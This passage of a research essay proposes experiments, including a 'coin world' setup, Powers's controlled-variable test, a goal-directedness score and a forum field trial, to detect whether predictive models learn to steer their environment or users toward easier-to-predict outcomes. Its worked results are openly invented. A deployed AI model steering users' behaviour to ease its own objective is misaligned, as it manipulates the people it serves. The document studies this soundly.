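The experimenters should check the digit forecasts first. If the model still predicts zeros after the old quiet guess, it hasn't learned the new rule, and its guesses can't be used to tell whether it would adapt. If it predicts zeros after the new quiet guess but keeps making the old one, it has learned the new rule but isn't using it to choose its guesses, so it would be steering by habit.

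Models rewarded under only one rule are likely to have such habits. Some of the models in the signal-passing runs should therefore train in a world where the rule changes every few hundred rounds.

### Powers's test for a controlled variable

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes a way to identify which quantity a system is controlling. A person watched four bars of light move up and down a screen, each pushed by its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four bars, two of them in the opposite direction from the other two. The person chose one bar and held it steady while the others wandered.

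To identify the chosen bar, Powers added the variance of the handle to the variance of each bar's disturbance, which gave the variance expected in that bar's position if the two were unrelated. He then compared this with the observed variance. The controlled bar varied much less than expected because the handle's movements cancelled its disturbance. In simple versions of the task, the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99 in magnitude, although the person could see the disturbance only through its effect on the bar.

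In the coin world, the quantity could be the number of noisy rounds in every 100. The model's guesses decide half of the rounds, and the experimenters decide the other half, varying how many of them are noisy. Suppose the experimenters' count of noisy rounds has a variance of 100. If the model guesses at random, its own count has a variance of 12.5, and the total has the expected variance of 112.5. If the model instead offsets half of each disturbance, the variance of its own count rises to 37.5. The expected variance of the total is then 137.5, but the observed variance of the total is only 37.5.

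Powers also checks whether the system can sense the quantity it seems to control. When he covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the other bars made no difference. The experimenters can run the same check on the model by blanking out the digits in its context. If the regulation continues, something else is causing it.

A model could steer strongly and still fail Powers's test, because if it already makes the quiet guess every time, it can't respond when the experimenters add noise. A model that holds noise at a set level would pass, and would make noisy guesses when the world became quieter than that level. Powers's test can therefore reveal a reference value that the choice test would miss.

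### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it pursues that thing helps to predict its behaviour. For a utility function U, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers the system's decisions. In each one, s is what the system observed, d is the option it chose, and n is the number of options. The average is over what the system really does. π_β is the behaviour to expect from something that pursues U with competence β. For a single decision,

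π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The score measures how much better than random guessing an observer does at predicting the system's choices from the goal, using the best-fitting β.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. With the best-fitting β, the mouse's choices have an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In the coin world, a model that makes the quiet guess 81 per cent of the time would score 0.21 per round for the goal of getting zeros.

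The score is a useful summary but can't replace the other tests. A system that consistently avoids a goal scores as high as one that pursues it, so researchers also have to report which of the two the system does. A model with a built-in bias towards the word "heads" would also score 0.21 if it guessed heads 81 per cent of the time and heads happened to be the quiet guess.

Comparing scores between live and recorded runs would be a mistake, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for anything the system's decisions can't affect. A model could therefore score 0.21 in a live run while another making identical guesses in a recorded run scored zero.

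The score also depends on which variables the experimenters choose. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score when measured against its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The coin experiment should use the later digits instead. If a system pursues something nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This objection matters less here because the experiment only compares the same quantity across conditions.

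### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted result of the choice test. In the last row, the experimenters fix the model's digit forecast at 5 per cent for 0, with the rest divided equally among the other digits. This is a fixed prior, which Murray-Smith and colleagues call a preference prior. The average digit loss is then 3.00 after a quiet guess and 2.12 after a noisy one, so the model can lower its loss only by making the world noisier.

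| Condition | Loop alone suffices | Training signal decides | A fixed prior is necessary | Only drift occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, signal blocked | no lean | no lean | no lean | no consistent lean |
| Recorded, updating, signal passes | no lean | no lean | no lean | no consistent lean |
| Live, frozen, signal blocked | quiet | no lean | no lean | no consistent lean |
| Live, updating, signal blocked | quiet | no lean | no lean | no consistent lean |
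| Live, updating, signal passes | quiet | quiet | no lean | no consistent lean |
| Live, frozen after the signal has passed | quiet | quiet | no lean | no consistent lean |
| Live, updating, signal passes, digit forecast fixed | noisy | noisy | noisy | no consistent lean |

The table leaves out recorded runs with frozen weights after the signal has passed. A model could still lean in those runs because of a tendency it had already learned, so a lean would be weak evidence about the feedback loop.

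The view that a loop alone is enough is stronger than Kulveit and Hadshar's claim, which relies partly on later training. This stronger view would be refuted if live models with a blocked signal did not lean, even at full capacity and with no delay. The result would count only if those models forecast the digits well and models in the signal-passing runs did lean.

Two results would refute the view that the training signal determines whether a model becomes agent-like. One is a consistent quiet lean that appears in live runs with the signal blocked but not in the recorded runs. The other is no lean at all after long training with the signal unblocked.

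If a model leans towards quiet when evidence can revise all its expectations, steering doesn't require a fixed prior. Krueger and colleagues' population-based learners already count against the view that it does, since nothing held their predictions fixed. A more cautious version is that a fixed prior is one way to get steering, and that a model with one needs only a live loop to steer. In that case, the model in the last row should lean towards noisy even with the signal blocked, and finding no lean there would refute this version.

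Individual runs can wander under the drift view, but the view is wrong if separate runs wander in the same direction much more often than chance would explain.

A quiet lean in the signal-passing runs would be unsurprising, because the training rule rewards it directly. These runs are mainly meant to show that the experiment can detect steering when it occurs.

### An example with invented numbers

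All the results in this example are invented. The main comparison is between live and recorded runs with updating weights, a blocked signal, full capacity and no delay. Each live run is paired with a recorded one, and each pair's result is the difference between their leans over the last 1,000 rounds.

The experimenters decide beforehand that a difference of 3 percentage points would matter. A pilot study suggests that the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points between pairs. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about

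(1.96 + 1.28)² × (5 / 3)² ≈ 29 pairs

They run 32 pairs of models to allow for error in the pilot estimate. The sample size is the number of pairs, not the number of guesses, because guesses from one model share the same training history. With 1,000 guesses per model, chance in drawing the guesses contributes only a fifth of the variance between pairs, so longer runs wouldn't help much. Krueger and colleagues' five Q-learning runs didn't all end the same way, which shows the danger of using too few seeds.

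Suppose the average difference across 32 pairs is 0.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to 2.2 points. Suppose also that models in the signal-passing runs make the quiet guess 78 per cent of the time, close to the calculated 81. These results would show that the models could learn to steer, but that the loop alone didn't make them lean by as much as 3 points. That would refute the loop-alone view for models and loops of this kind. If the signal-passing runs showed no lean either, the 0.4 points would be very weak evidence against that view, because the models might have been unable to learn to steer.

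If the average difference had instead been 4 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 5.8, the experimenters would need to look for a leak in the training program, such as a step that silently discards runs with high losses. If they found none, and the lean reversed when the rule did, the result would be strong evidence against the view that the training signal determines the outcome.

### Other explanations for the results

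*Imitation* is easy to exclude in the coin world but much harder with an ordinary language model. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, 2023) found that agents trained to imitate experts could later experiment to discover, and then use, causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models trained only on next-word prediction could also generalise such strategies from a few examples with explanations. An ordinary language model might therefore pass the reversal test because it had learned from text how people experiment. It would be much better evidence if a model trained only on the coin transcripts passed.

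*Plain learning* lowers the loss without any steering. To separate learning from steering, the experimenters can save random-guess transcripts and score the model on them before and after the run. Suppose the model's average digit loss falls from 1.30 to 0.39 in the live loop, but only from 1.30 to 1.04 on the saved transcripts. Better forecasting then accounts for 0.26 of the 0.91 drop, and easier data for the other 0.65.

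Small models may fail to steer because they can't learn how. Krueger and colleagues made their tests extremely simple because limited capacity, too little training or bad luck can keep a learner from pursuing an incentive it would otherwise pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem and combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal representations. In the coin world, a probe could check whether the model, when it forecasts the coin, already represents which guess will bring zeros.

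The signal-passing runs show whether a small model can learn to steer, but not whether a larger one would start steering without a reward, as Hubinger thinks possible. Small networks may find different solutions from large ones, so a null result in a model with a few million weights is weak evidence about one with a trillion. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would at least show whether the tendency to steer grows with model size.

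### A version for real retraining

The retraining loop involves people, so nobody can rerun it with the same inputs. But a company could run a similar experiment on, say, 40 separate online forums, with the users' consent. Each forum would get its own copy of an assistant, which the company would train further every three months. Half of the copies would each train on text from their own forum, and the other half would each train on text from another copy's forum. This swap adapts Krueger and colleagues' context swapping to generations of models.

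Within each half, the company also varies how it chooses between candidate versions. For some forums, it keeps the version that best predicts recent text from the people that version served. For the others, it keeps the version that best predicts an archive from before the experiment, which no assistant could have influenced. If the steering comes from the training signal, it should be strongest when a copy stays with its own forum and the company chooses versions using recent text from that forum.

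A shadow copy of the model can train on the same forum's text without posting. This is the field equivalent of a recorded run, and it shows which habits a model learns just from reading the forum.

The choice test needs two equally common and equally helpful phrasings, one of which tends to get stock replies. The company can estimate this from random trials before the first retraining, then check whether later versions use that phrasing more than their shadow copies do. For the reversal test, it could change the reply buttons so that the other phrasing gets the stock replies.

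Experimenters should use a separate model, frozen before the experiment, to measure how predictable people's posts are. Otherwise, the forum would look more predictable if the assistant only got better at prediction. Even then, greater predictability wouldn't prove steering, because people and an assistant can develop shared habits through ordinary retraining.

The company should also measure how much the assistant affects the forum. Fybish and Susnjak discuss a related idea, which Hardt and colleagues call performative power, and note that firms with a lot of it can steer people towards more profitable outcomes. If posts look the same in similar forums with and without an assistant, the assistant's outputs barely feed back into its inputs, and every explanation would predict a lack of steering.

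With four groups of ten forums, the field version could detect only large effects, and four generations would take a year. This makes it a poor test of whether a loop can make a predictor steer, but it is better suited to checking whether an effect already found in the coin world also occurs among real users.
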